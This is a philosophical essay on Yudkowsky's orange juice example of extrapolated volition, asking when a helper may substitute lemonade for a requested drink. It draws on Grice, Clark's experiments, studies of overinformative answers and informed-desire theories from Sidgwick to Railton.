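# Extrapolated Volition and the Orange Juice Case: Acting on What Someone Would Want

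## The orange juice request and the terms needed to discuss it

Extrapolated volition is a theory in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what sort of property goodness is. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed it. On his account, "right" refers to what we would conclude if we knew more, had considered more arguments and understood ourselves better. He introduces the theory with a domestic scene about a drink, which most people find easier to accept than the theory itself. The scene raises the everyday problem of what to do for a person whose request rests on a false belief.

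### The case and its origin

The orange juice case comes from *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an essay on Arbital, a reference site about mathematics and AI alignment. A friend asks you to bring them orange juice from the refrigerator. You find no orange juice, but there is some lemonade. You imagine that your friend would want the lemonade if they knew what you now know about the refrigerator, so you bring it. Yudkowsky then restates this in more abstract terms. You had a model of your friend's mind and way of deciding, which he calls their "volition". You "extrapolated" the volition by imagining a version of that mind with better information about the refrigerator.

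Yudkowsky does not say why the friend wants juice, whether you could have called out to ask, or whether the friend was glad of the lemonade. He calls the scene "a simple example", and he repeats it in a companion essay, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which deals with a related proposal about what a very advanced AI should do. The scene illustrates the words "extrapolate" and "volition" but proves nothing about the meaning of "right". Yudkowsky argues for the theory later in the essay, from other starting points such as the ordinary conviction that a person can think something right and be mistaken. A reader could accept or reject the theory whether or not they found the lemonade presumptuous.

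The essay has no byline, but an archived index of the site, Arbital's *By Likes*, lists Yudkowsky as its author. The index also presents the case as a question about whether you should bring lemonade to someone who wants orange juice when you know there is none. Arbital began as a would-be successor to Wikipedia and ended in 2017, according to the discussion forum LessWrong, which has since taken over its pages. LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* dates Yudkowsky and others' writing there to roughly 2015 to 2017, so the juice case is probably from those years. The idea behind it is about a decade older. Yudkowsky (2004) explained it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with an example about Fred and two boxes.

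### What the friend asks for and what the friend wants

The *literal request* is what the words ask for, which here is orange juice from that refrigerator. Nobody can carry it out, because the juice is not there. The *intended request* is what the speaker means the helper to do, given a purpose they both can recognise. If the two have just mowed a lawn in August, the friend probably means something like "get me a cold drink, preferably orange juice", and lemonade would satisfy that. If the friend is standing over a mixing bowl with a recipe open, the intended request may be as narrow as the literal one.

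Even on a generous reading, the intended request covers only what the speaker means to convey, and people want many things they don't mean to convey by asking for a drink. Yudkowsky draws a related distinction in a one-line entry in another index, Arbital's *By Editor*, between "give Alice the apple" and "give Alice what she wants". The first instruction names an object, while the second refers to Alice's wants in general and leaves whoever follows it to find out what they are. A helper who treats every request for juice as the second, open-ended kind has taken on a much larger job than the friend asked for.

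A person has a *final desire* for something when they want it for its own sake, and an *instrumental desire* when they want it as a means to something else. A thirsty friend wants the juice instrumentally, because it will relieve the thirst. A friend who loves the taste of oranges may want that taste for its own sake, and lemonade cannot supply it. Many people who ask for juice presumably want it for both reasons and have never worked out how much each one matters.

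The distinction matters here because instrumental desires depend on beliefs. The friend wants the juice in the refrigerator partly because they believe it is there and will quench their thirst. Once they learn there is none, wanting that juice no longer gives them a reason to send someone to the kitchen, although they are just as thirsty as before.

An *informed preference* is what a person would prefer if they knew the relevant facts. In the plain case there are two such facts: the juice has run out, and there is lemonade. A friend who knew only that the juice had run out might ask for water or decide to walk to the shop. Knowing about the lemonade gives them another option to compare. Preferences are always comparisons, so "the friend would prefer lemonade" is incomplete until the alternatives are specified. The friend may prefer lemonade to having nothing to drink, but still prefer iced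 water, or fresh orange juice in ten minutes, to lemonade.

A helper also has to decide which facts are relevant. Yudkowsky's helper imagines only that the friend knows what is in one refrigerator. A more ambitious helper might imagine that the friend also knows the sugar content of every drink in it and the latest dental research.

*Extrapolation* means working out what a person would want after a stated change. In the orange juice case, the helper forms a picture of how the friend decides, changes one thing in it (the friend now knows what is in the refrigerator), and predicts what the friend would then ask for. The helper can get any of these steps wrong, even after getting the earlier ones right, so the result is an estimate of the friend's informed preference and may not match it.

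Yudkowsky lists three directions of extrapolation: knowing more facts, being able to consider and assess more arguments, and "reflectivity", by which he means greater self-knowledge and to some degree greater self-control. The choice of lemonade depends only on the first. Philosophers use the term *idealised self* for an imagined version of a person with better information and reasoning, whose wishes a theory relies on. In the companion essay, Yudkowsky writes "want*" for what such a self would want, to distinguish this from what the actual person wants now. The two selves hardly differ in the orange juice case, because the idealised friend is the same friend after looking in the refrigerator.

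Yudkowsky uses *volition* in two senses. In the juice passage, it means the friend's mind and decision process, which is the helper's starting point. More broadly, he uses it to mean what a person would want if their mistakes were corrected, as opposed to what they decide or say. In this broader sense, the friend decided on orange juice and asked for it, but their volition may have been for lemonade. Arguments about whether acting on someone's volition respects them concern the broader sense.

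### Four responses

A helper who finds the lemonade and no orange juice has at least these courses open:

- go back and report that there is no orange juice;
- report it, offer lemonade and ask;
- bring lemonade unasked;
- bring something else that the helper judges better for the friend, such as water.

A bare report is honest but slightly unhelpful, since it gives the friend only one of the two relevant facts and they may have to ask what else there is. An offer gives both. It also makes most of the extrapolation unnecessary, because the helper no longer has to imagine what the friend would want if they knew what was in the refrigerator. The friend now knows and can say. The helper only has to guess that lemonade is worth mentioning.

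Bringing lemonade and bringing water are both cases of *substitution*, which means providing something other than what the person requested because the helper thinks it serves them. But they have different standards for success. Someone who brings lemonade unasked is predicting what the friend would choose, and has made a mistake if the friend would have turned it down. If the helper instead brings water for the friend's good, they may expect a complaint and still think water was the right choice.

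Yudkowsky favours the helper who tries to predict the friend's choice. In the companion essay on Arbital, he considers how to help someone with circular preferences about pizza toppings. Bad ways to help include bringing your own favourite topping when the person would rather have any of the others, and giving a vegetarian pepperoni because it would taste best to them. The helper who brings pepperoni may be right about the taste but still disregards something the person cares about, and the juice case as Yudkowsky tells it does not justify that.

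### Six variants

Readers of the plain case tend to assume a purpose, usually thirst, without noticing, and the lemonade then looks obviously right. The six variants below were invented for this discussion and do not come from Yudkowsky. Each settles something he leaves open or changes one of his facts.

Suppose first that the friend is thirsty and both people know it. Bringing lemonade without asking is a good response, perhaps the best, since it relieves the thirst and spares the friend a discussion. But tap water would relieve the thirst too. A helper who chooses lemonade over water is also assuming that someone who asks for orange juice wants a drink that is cold, sweet and sharp. That is a reasonable inference from the request, so the helper is still using the literal words to guess what the friend wants, even after giving up on fulfilling them.

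If the friend needs the orange juice for a recipe, such as a cake, lemonade won't work. This friend wants the juice as a means to an end, just as the thirsty friend does, so wanting something as a means doesn't by itself justify a substitute. The substitute must also serve the same end. The helper should tell the friend about the shortage promptly, because the friend may want to send someone to the shop before baking.

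Suppose the friend is thirsty again but allergic to an ingredient of the lemonade. A helper who knows this will not bring it. Yudkowsky's method of extrapolation is to give the imagined friend the helper's knowledge of the refrigerator. If only the friend knows about the allergy, the helper can do this perfectly and still get the answer wrong, because the helper lacks a fact about the friend and needs to learn it from them. Offering the lemonade and asking would quickly reveal the allergy. Handing over the bottle might too, if the friend reads the label. Handing over a poured glass is riskier, because the friend may not recognize the drink.

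A friend might ask for "orange juice or nothing". This request covers the case where there is no orange juice, so the helper should come back empty-handed and say why. Anyone who brings lemonade anyway must claim that the friend did not mean the condition, had forgotten how much they like lemonade, or would drop the condition on reflection. Any of these could be true, but none follows from what is in the refrigerator, because the friend has already allowed for there being no orange juice.

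Sometimes the helper can't ask, as when the friend has requested a glass of juice on their desk for when they come out of a two-hour exam, and can't take messages until then. The helper can't offer lemonade and wait for an answer, and can report the lack of orange juice only in a note. Any choice, including leaving nothing, relies on a guess about what the friend would want. If the friend seems clearly thirsty and there is no sign of an allergy, lemonade with a note seems better than a note alone, and the friend loses very little if the guess is wrong. The helper's understanding of the friend is no more accurate than when asking is possible, and it is harder to check.

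In the last variant, orange juice is available, but the helper thinks water would be healthier. Of the four responses, only substituting water fits, and that is hard to defend. The helper should bring the juice, because the friend very likely knows that water contains less sugar and chose juice with that in mind. Yudkowsky's companion essay describes a similar case in which someone asks for orange juice, but the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous, so the helper should not bring it. He uses the case to argue against the naive notion that helping people means giving them whatever they ask for, and he specifies that the person is not trying to poison themselves. In both cases the juice is available and less healthy than water, but the cases differ in what the friend knows and how they would react to learning more. Learning about the poison would immediately reverse their choice, while a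 reminder about sugar would annoy most adults without changing theirs.

The refrigerator holds the same things in the variants about thirst, the recipe, the allergy, the condition and the examination, but the best response ranges from bringing lemonade without a word to bringing nothing. What the friend would want if they knew about the refrigerator therefore depends on facts about the friend that the plain case does not give. People who assume the same facts, and who agree that the thirsty friend should get lemonade, can still disagree about whether the friend already wanted it when they asked, since they wanted a cold drink, or would want it only after learning the facts. They can disagree about how far such guessing extends, and whether a helper who may correct a belief about a shelf may also correct the friend's reasoning or values. They can also disagree about who may act on the guess,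 because the friend can still have a claim to make the choice even if the helper is right about the lemonade.

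## The view that the friend already wants the lemonade

Yudkowsky explains the lemonade by imagining a version of the friend who has looked in the refrigerator. A simpler explanation, which doesn't need this imagined friend, is that the actual friend already wants a cold drink. They asked for orange juice to get one, and now that the juice has run out, lemonade serves the desire they had when they asked. The helper uses knowledge the friend lacks to serve the friend as they are now.

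### The case for doing without an imagined friend

A passenger tells a taxi driver to take the bridge to the station. The driver has heard on the radio that the bridge is closed and takes the tunnel. This is sensible because the passenger wants to reach the station and the tunnel leads there. Only the driver has to know about the closure, so we can explain the choice without imagining what the passenger would want if they had heard the news too.

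The orange juice case has the same structure. The false belief about the refrigerator undermines only the instrumental desire for juice, and lemonade would satisfy the final desire for a cold drink. The reason for bringing lemonade does not depend on what the friend would want in some other situation.

This explanation also works for the recipe, the allergy and the request for "orange juice or nothing". In each case the helper identifies the friend's desires, including standing ones such as the desire to stay well, and asks which things in the kitchen would satisfy them.

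Another attraction of this explanation is that the friend can correct a helper who is wrong about what the friend wants now. If the helper appealed instead to what a better-informed version of the friend would want, the helper could answer any complaint by saying that it came from the less informed version.

"The friend already wants the lemonade" may mean that the friend has a desire for lemonade, or only that lemonade would satisfy a desire the friend has. Someone looking for a two-bedroom flat near the river may never have heard of the one on the corner that fits the description. That flat would satisfy their desire, but it would be odd to say they already wanted that particular flat. The same is true of the friend and a bottle of lemonade they do not know about. The second, weaker reading is the plausible one, and it is enough to give the helper a reason to act.

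### What the friend means by asking

The British philosopher Paul Grice's work on language gives the view some support. *Meaning* (1957) analyses what a speaker means in terms of intentions. Roughly, the speaker intends to produce some effect in a hearer, and intends the hearer to recognise that intention and respond partly because of it. *Logic and Conversation* (1975) describes how hearers work out the intention from the words. They assume that the speaker is cooperating and look for an interpretation on which the remark makes sense. In one example, a man standing beside a car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by conveys that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell, without saying either.

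According to *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* (Warstadt, Agha and Franke, 2026), Grice held that speakers generally try to be truthful and clear and to give the right amount of relevant information, but he left relevance largely undeveloped. One of the paper's examples shows why relevance is hard to define from the words alone. Someone asks whether a wedding will be outside, and another person replies that they will be close by with an umbrella. The reply doesn't answer the question, but it addresses the likely reason for asking it.

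Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, drew on Grice and the philosopher John Searle to describe remarks that carry several meanings, each conveyed by means of the one before. A dinner guest who says the soup needs salt makes a claim about the soup and, by making it, asks for the salt. The hearer can work this out because both people know they are at dinner and that the salt is within the hearer's reach, and because the hearer can guess what the guest is trying to achieve. Clark thought linguists had made too little use of speakers' goals and plans in explaining such remarks.

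These points help to show that a request for orange juice can convey a wish for a drink, but not that it conveys a wish for lemonade. On Grice's account, a speaker means something only if they intend the hearer to recognise it, and a friend who assumes there is juice has probably formed no intention about what to do without it. The helper can learn the friend's purpose by interpreting the request, but still has to judge what else would serve that purpose, because the friend has not communicated this.

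### What a report of desire leaves unstated

Delia Graff Fara (2013) pointed out in *Specifying Desires* that a sentence can truly report a desire while being less specific than the desire itself. For example, "Fiona wants to catch a fish" is true even though a poisoned minnow would not satisfy any desire she has, because she wants an edible fish big enough for a meal.

"The friend wants orange juice" has the same kind of gap. A helper who brought a teaspoonful, or a carton that went off last week, would have supplied orange juice without satisfying the friend's desire. Fara's point therefore undermines the idea that the literal request is a safe guide to what the friend wants, and that helpers go wrong only when they look beyond it.

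But Fiona's case doesn't support the claim that the friend already wants lemonade. Her desire is narrower than the report of it, so every way of satisfying it is still a way of catching a fish. The friend's desire would have to be broader than the words "orange juice", broad enough to include a drink with no orange in it, and Fara's example provides no reason to expect that. A defender of the view has to show that the friend has a second desire, for a cold drink, and that it explains the request. This is easy if the friend has just mowed the lawn, but a friend who drinks orange juice every morning and nothing else may have only the narrow desire.

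### Philosophers who defend unidealised desires

The view is related to views in the philosophy of welfare, the study of what makes a life go well for the person living it. According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Many desire theorists count only informed desires, because people want things that harm them. Peter Railton's Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who craves milk when clear fluids would do him more good, is a standard example. Several philosophers have argued that this restriction is unnecessary.

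Mark Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, argued that informed-desire theories face serious objections and that the usual reasons for adopting them are weaker than they look. He concluded that desire theorists should drop the appeal to improved information. The orange juice case suggests why this is tempting. The mistake about the refrigerator affects a desire for a means, and a theory that counts only what people want for its own sake can ignore that desire without appealing to improved information.

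In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Chris Heathwood (2005) defended actual desires against a longer list of apparent counterexamples, including ill-informed and irrational desires. He relies mainly on distinguishing what is good for someone in itself from what is good for them once all its effects are counted. If a friend wants to drink juice that happens to be poisonous, satisfying that desire is good as far as it goes, on Heathwood's approach, but drinking the juice is bad for them overall because it would frustrate many other desires that they have or would have had. Heathwood can explain this by appealing only to desires that people actually have at some time.

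In *Why Subjectivists About Welfare Needn't Idealize*, Eden Lin (2019) proposes a position he calls Same World Subjectivism. According to this view, whether something would be good for a person depends on the attitudes they would have in the world where they get it. If the friend drinks the lemonade and is pleased to have it, that attitude counts, and we don't need to ask what the friend would want with perfect information.

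These three defences are about what benefits people. They do not settle whether a helper may act on a guess about what benefits someone. They also differ in ways that matter to the orange juice case. Heathwood and Lin both allow a person's later desires and attitudes to count, so someone can agree with them that idealisation is unnecessary and still deny that the friend *already* wants the lemonade.

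### How people respond to a purpose

Experiments can test whether helpers work from a person's purpose. In one of Clark's experiments, a woman telephoned 100 liquor merchants in the San Francisco area, asked whether a fifth of Jim Beam (about 750 ml of bourbon) cost more than five dollars, and wrote down their replies. Before asking, she told 50 of them that she wanted to buy some bourbon and the other 50 that she had five dollars to spend.

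With the five-dollar introduction, 66 per cent of merchants answered the literal question with a yes or no, whether or not they also gave the price, compared with 48 per cent with the neutral introduction. The merchants seem to have noticed that a caller with exactly five dollars has an obvious use for a plain yes or no. The effect is modest, and Clark's test statistic (z = 1.74) passes the conventional 5 per cent threshold only on a one-sided test.

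Merchants gave the price about as often whichever purpose the caller stated: 68 per cent did after the neutral introduction and 66 per cent after the other. In *Who thinks wh-questions are exhaustive?*, Moyer and Degen say that merchants were more likely to give the exact price to the caller who wanted bourbon, but that is true only of replies that gave the price and nothing else (48 against 32 per cent). Their own example shows the general point more clearly. A tourist who asks where to find coffee wants one café, while a food journalist who asks the same question may want all of them.

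Clark's next experiment is closer to the orange juice case. A caller telephoned 200 restaurants and asked about credit cards. Clark supposed that a restaurateur would assume she wanted to decide whether to eat there, so wanted to know how she could pay, and so wanted to know whether the restaurant took a card she owned. If the restaurant took no cards, Clark expected the restaurateur to consider the broader goal of knowing how to pay, and perhaps mention other ways. A helper who finds no juice and thinks of the friend's thirst is likewise considering the goal behind the request.

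The wording of the question also mattered, in a way that counts against treating a specific request as a rough expression of a general desire. When the caller asked about Master Charge by name, 94 per cent of the restaurateurs who could say yes did so and added nothing, and when she asked about American Express, all of them did. When she asked whether the restaurant took "any kinds of credit cards", only 10 per cent stopped at yes, and the rest named the cards they took. Clark's explanation is that a caller who names one card probably owns only that one, since otherwise she would have asked a broader question. By the same reasoning, a friend who asks for orange juice rather than "something cold" gives the helper some evidence that orange juice in particular matters to them.

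### The iced tea experiments

In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) studied a situation much closer to the missing juice. In one scenario, participants imagined tending a bar that had only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay when a customer asked, "Do you have iced tea?" A plain "no" would answer the question. Participants typed their own replies, and the researchers sorted the replies by which drinks they mentioned.

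The researchers recruited 162 people online for the first experiment and dropped four who failed an attention check. Each participant saw four of the 30 scenes. Every scene offered a best alternative to the missing item (iced coffee), something similar but less suitable (soda) and something unrelated (Chardonnay). The scenes gave little hint of why the customer was asking, so participants had to guess the purpose from the question. The researchers built the scenes in pairs, so that the best alternative in one was the unrelated item in the other.

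*Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) reports a follow-up in which 52% of replies offered only the best alternative. Another 20% offered nothing, 18% mentioned the similar item, 10% listed everything available, and almost none picked out the unrelated item.

Iced coffee resembles iced tea in many ways, so these replies might reflect only that resemblance. The second experiment tested this. The researchers recruited 130 people, of whom 119 remained after exclusions, and used 12 scenes. Each scene had two versions, with the same question and items but a different purpose. In one scene from Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins's *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*, someone asks you for a blanket. You have none to spare, but you do have a sleeping bag, some bubble wrap, a pillow and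 a carpet. In one version the person is having friends to stay the night, and in the other they need to pack a large mirror. The sleeping bag suits the guests and the bubble wrap suits the mirror, but the researchers judged the pillow most like a blanket in general.

People adjusted their offers to the purpose. They mentioned an item more often in the version it suited than in the other. Resemblance alone cannot explain this, because a sleeping bag resembles a blanket equally well in both. Still, people agreed less on a single best item than they did in the bar. Of the replies, 33% offered only the most suitable item, and another third mentioned a less suitable one or some combination. Only the item most like the request appeared in 10%, while 3% listed every option and 8% offered none. The remaining 13% fitted none of these descriptions.

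The 2025 paper adds two smaller studies of what people think they are doing. In one, 50 participants read a reply that offered the best alternative, then explained why the reply was reasonable. Of their explanations, 43% appealed to the asker's goals or preferences, 20% to features useful for those goals, and 21% to general similarity. The researchers call this mild support for their account, which seems right, since explaining someone else's reply is a different task from composing one. In the other study, 35 people suggested goals the asker might have. About 35% of the suggestions were about getting the requested item or something with the same useful features, and 42% were more specific, such as getting it for a friend.

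Participants in the 2023 experiments could reply only in words, so they could offer the iced coffee but not serve it. Offering a drink takes a few seconds and leaves the customer free to refuse, so a person might sensibly offer one even if they think the customer will probably say no. The 0.52 therefore measures how often people offer the most suitable substitute, not how many would bring it unasked.

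The researchers also asked 453 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how happy someone who wanted one item would be to get another. According to Linglib, an online code library that reconstructs models from linguistics, the average ratings were 96 for the item the person wanted, 57 for the best alternative, 36 for the similar item and 24 for the unrelated one. If people wanted iced tea purely as a cold drink, and iced coffee were just as good a cold drink, the first two ratings should be close. The gap of nearly 40 points suggests that raters thought the asker cared about the particular item as well as the purpose it served. A substitute can be clearly worth offering even if it leaves a good part of the original desire unsatisfied.

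### Working out the purpose from the request

A helper might infer a present desire using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose that before your friend asks for anything, you think there is a 0.8 chance that they are thirsty and a 0.2 chance that they are baking, and that these are the only possibilities. A thirsty friend would ask for orange juice with probability 0.5, and a baking friend would ask for it with probability 0.9. Your friend then asks for orange juice.

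The chance that they are thirsty and ask for juice is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The chance that they are baking and ask for juice is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The request has ruled out everything else, so the probability of thirst is now

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.18) ≈ 0.69.

Thirst is still a better guess than baking a cake, but the request makes thirst slightly less likely than before, because bakers ask for orange juice more reliably than thirsty people do.

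The result depends heavily on how often thirsty people ask for a specific drink. If your friend usually asks for "a drink" when thirsty and names orange juice only one time in five, the probability of thirst is 0.16 / 0.34, or about 0.47, and baking becomes slightly more likely than thirst. Clark makes the same point about credit cards. Visible evidence matters even more. With the original figures, suppose there is also a mixing bowl on the counter, which you would expect to see nine times in ten if your friend is baking and one time in ten if they are only thirsty. The probability of thirst then falls from 0.69 to about 0.20.

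So far the calculation deals only with the friend's present purpose, as the view requires. But the helper also needs the probability that lemonade suits a thirsty friend. If it is 0.9, the probability that the friend is thirsty and lemonade suits them is about 0.62. The calculation is the same whether 0.9 is the proportion of thirsty friends whose desire is already broad enough to include lemonade or the proportion who would take it if somebody told them about the refrigerator.

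Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant answers to polar questions*, developed a full model of this kind for the iced tea question. It represents the customer's situation as a decision problem, which consists of the possible states of the bar, the drinks the customer could choose, how much each would please them, and what they believe about the stock. The answerer uses Bayes' rule to infer the decision problem from the question. Someone who wanted iced coffee would have asked about iced coffee, so a question about iced tea points mainly to a desire for iced tea. The answerer then scores each possible reply as

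(1 − β) × informativeness + β × value for the customer's decision − cost of the reply,

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much practical usefulness counts against plain information.

Linglib works through a simplified version in which wanting iced tea is five times as likely as wanting any one of the other drinks. Converted to a 100-point scale, mentioning the iced coffee is worth about 56 to the customer, the soda 42 and the Chardonnay 33. Listing all three is worth about 71, because it covers every possible desire. Mentioning only the iced coffee still comes out ahead in the model, because the full list takes three times as much effort. The people who offered a single drink may likewise have been trying to type less as well as to pick out what the customer wanted.

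The table compares the replies people gave in the first experiment with those the full model predicts.

| Reply to the request for iced tea | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Best alternative only | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| No alternative | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Similar item | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Everything available | 0.10 | under 0.01 |
| Unrelated item | 0.00 | under 0.01 |

The model fits well, except that real people list everything far more often than it predicts. According to Linglib, the model matches these replies best when β is 0.96, which gives practical usefulness nearly all the weight. For the scenes with two purposes, such as the blanket, the best value is only 0.29. Such a low value is surprising because the experiment was designed to bring out the effect of purposes, and it is a reason not to read β as a measure of how much people care about each other's goals. Linglib also reports that a separate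 fitting run produced different values.

The model calculates the value of a reply by assuming that the customer hears it, revises their beliefs about the stock and then chooses the best drink available. It holds fixed how much each drink would please the customer. A defender of present desires can point out that the model doesn't idealise what the customer likes, and Yudkowsky can reply that the answerer is still imagining a customer who knows what is behind the bar. Both descriptions are correct, so a good fit between the model and people's replies cannot show which one explains why the substitute is a good choice.

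The researchers also used three language models, which newer systems have since replaced, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. In the second experiment's scenes, OpenAI's GPT-3 listed every available item in 42% of its replies when given no example, compared with 3% for people. After one worked question and answer, it offered only the most suitable item in 54% of its replies, more often than people did. An explanation of the reasoning without a sample reply helped much less. In the 2025 follow-up, the team used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to fill in parts of the Hawkins model. Its ratings of how happy people would be with a substitute correlated at 0.92 with human ratings, but it was less reliable at judging whether a longer reply was true. Combinations that kept guessing the goal and choosing a reply as separate steps matched people better than one prompt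 that described the whole task. Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model, again listed too much when used on its own.

### When no present desire settles the matter

Suppose the refrigerator holds lemonade and ginger beer. The friend's desire for a cold drink covers both, so if the friend has no other relevant desire, the helper may bring either. Yet the friend might well have a firm preference as soon as they heard the options. A helper who says "they'd rather have the lemonade" is then predicting the result of a comparison the friend has not yet made.

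A defender can answer that the friend has tastes as well as occasional desires. People want many things they are not thinking about, and someone who has always preferred lemonade to ginger beer still has that preference while asleep. This reply is reasonable when such a preference exists, but it is less convincing if the second bottle contains a birch-sap drink the friend has never heard of, because the friend has no preference about birch sap. A helper who knows the friend well may be confident that they would love it, but that confidence is about a desire that would form after the first sip.

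Lin's theory can count that sip as good for the friend, because the friend would have the right attitude in the world where they drink it. But the friend acquires that attitude through being helped, so although the theory avoids idealising them, it doesn't imply that they already wanted the birch sap.

Mixed motives raise a different problem. Suppose the friend wants both to quench their thirst and to taste oranges, and has never had to choose between the two. The kitchen has only cold lemonade and an orange at room temperature. Neither desire is mistaken. If asked, the friend might decide in a second which one should give way, but there may be no fact about it until they do. Counting the desires does not help, and measuring their strength helps only if they already have definite strengths before the friend decides.

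The defender's most natural reply is that the friend's present desire may include a disposition to choose lemonade, or the orange, on learning what the kitchen contains. The friend has this disposition now, just as a glass is fragile before anybody drops it. With this addition, the view can deal with the ginger beer and perhaps with the birch sap. But having a disposition to choose lemonade on learning the facts just means that the friend would choose lemonade if they learned the facts. This is the same as the informed preference, and to find out whether the friend has it, the helper must imagine them better informed.

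The view is therefore strongest when the friend has a definite purpose, the substitute serves it about as well as the original would have, and the shop has no other suitable substitute. A thirsty friend and a single bottle of lemonade come close to meeting those conditions. If the shop also had another suitable drink, the helper would have to predict which one the friend would choose.

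## The view that an informed wish is what counts

A helper who has to predict which of two drinks the friend would choose is already thinking about a friend who knows what the drinks are. Many philosophers would say the helper was doing this all along. On their view, lemonade is a good choice because the friend would prefer it if informed.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduced his term "volition" in 2004 with a case about a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. Fred guesses that it is in A and asks for that box, but the helper knows that it is in B. Yudkowsky lists several things the helper could do: advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him B, destroy A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into A, or let Fred make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Moving the diamond gives Fred both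 what he asked for and what he wanted. In the orange juice case, the helper could do both only by going out to buy juice.

Yudkowsky thinks that simply handing over box A would not help Fred, and he offers four ways of saying why:

- Fred is disappointed on opening box A and would have been happier opening box B.
- We can predict that Fred will look back and wish he had chosen B if he gets A, and will be satisfied if he gets B.
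- Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond", and chose A only because he guessed that the diamond was there.
- If Fred had known which box contained the diamond, he would have chosen B.

Only the last of these explanations needs a Fred who knows, when he chooses, something the actual Fred does not. The explanations about disappointment and regret compare what happens to Fred after he receives one box or the other. One of those futures will never happen, but in both of them Fred learns the truth in the ordinary way, by opening the box. The explanation about what Fred wanted concerns his present desire. On this explanation, Fred already wants diamonds, just as the friend already wants a cold drink.

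All four views favour box B in Yudkowsky's case, so we need other cases to separate them. Suppose Fred will lock his box in a vault unopened and die believing that it holds the diamond. He will feel no disappointment or regret, but he still wanted the diamond and would have chosen B if he had known. Now suppose Fred guessed correctly and the diamond is in A, but B contains a sapphire that he would much prefer if he knew about it. His desire for the box with the diamond favours A, but he would choose B if he knew what was in both boxes. A person's informed wish can therefore be for something they have never thought of wanting.

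In ordinary speech we would say "Fred wants box B". Yudkowsky explains that a Fred who knew the diamond was in box B would be so similar to today's Fred that we skip the extrapolation and attribute the wish to today's Fred. If he is right, people who say that the friend already wants the lemonade are using a kind of shorthand. But this way of speaking is just as easy to explain if Fred simply wants the diamond and the diamond is in box B, so it gives little support to either side.

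Yudkowsky also allows that what Fred would want may have no clear answer. Fred might refuse to consider that the diamond could be in B, refuse to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and still be indignant on finding A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition "muddled" in that case.

### From competent judges to gin and petrol

The idea is much older than Yudkowsky's essay. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces it to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. On this test, if someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that one does more for their well-being. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), applied the idea to a whole life. He suggested that a person's future good is what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw and adequately imagined the consequences of every course open to them. Sidgwick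 asked for a forecast "emotional as well as intellectual", because someone can know that a job involves long nights alone and have no sense of what those nights would be like.

The American philosopher Richard Brandt made this view more procedural in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called "cognitive psychotherapy". The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He wanted utilitarians to count the true preferences.

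Sobel gives two examples of what attracts people to such views. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail, so getting what she wants would leave her no better off. Someone else has no wish to eat pineapple but would benefit from trying it, because they would love it.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gives the best-known case about a drink in *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. The man's desire and false belief would explain why he drank it, but Williams concludes that he has no reason to drink it and only thinks he does.

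Williams notes that we can describe the man's desire in two ways. He wants to drink what is in this bottle, but only because he falsely believes it is gin. He also wants to drink gin, a desire that does not depend on that belief, but he is wrong to think this bottle would satisfy it. Neither desire gives him a reason to drink the petrol. The orange juice request also divides into a wish for the juice in that refrigerator and a wish for orange juice.

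According to Williams, a fact that a person doesn't know can also give them a reason to act, if knowing it would move them to do so, given their motives. He adds that the fact's relevance to their actions must be "fairly close and immediate". Otherwise we say only that they would have a reason if they knew. Williams leaves open exactly how close it must be. A bottle of lemonade in the next room presumably qualifies, but a café across the city giving away orange juice this afternoon may not.

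As Sobel acknowledges, the man in the petrol case wants gin throughout and is mistaken only about how to get it. The case therefore does not show that information should be allowed to change what a person wants for its own sake.

### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, worked out a fuller theory of what is good for a person. Peter Railton, an American philosopher, wanted to show that facts about value can be natural facts, which people discover by ordinary inquiry and which help to explain what happens to them. He starts from a person's wants, and compares wanting something to finding it sweet. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of facts about the sugar and facts about the taster. Wants can't simply be the measure of a person's good, however, because they often come from ignorance, confusion or lack of thought. Railton therefore corrects them in stages:

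1. Take an actual person, A, in A's actual circumstances.
2. Give A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with full knowledge of A's own body, mind, history and surroundings and of the laws of nature that govern them. A also becomes faultless at choosing means to ends. Railton calls the resulting idealised self A+.
3. Ask A+ what he would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if he were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances.
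4. Identify the facts about A and A's circumstances that A+ would rely on in answering. Railton calls them the "reduction basis".
5. In virtue of those facts, A has an *objective interest* in the thing A+ would want A to seek. Something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy one of A's objective interests.

Railton means good *for* the person, as distinct from morally good. Put more roughly, a person's good is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

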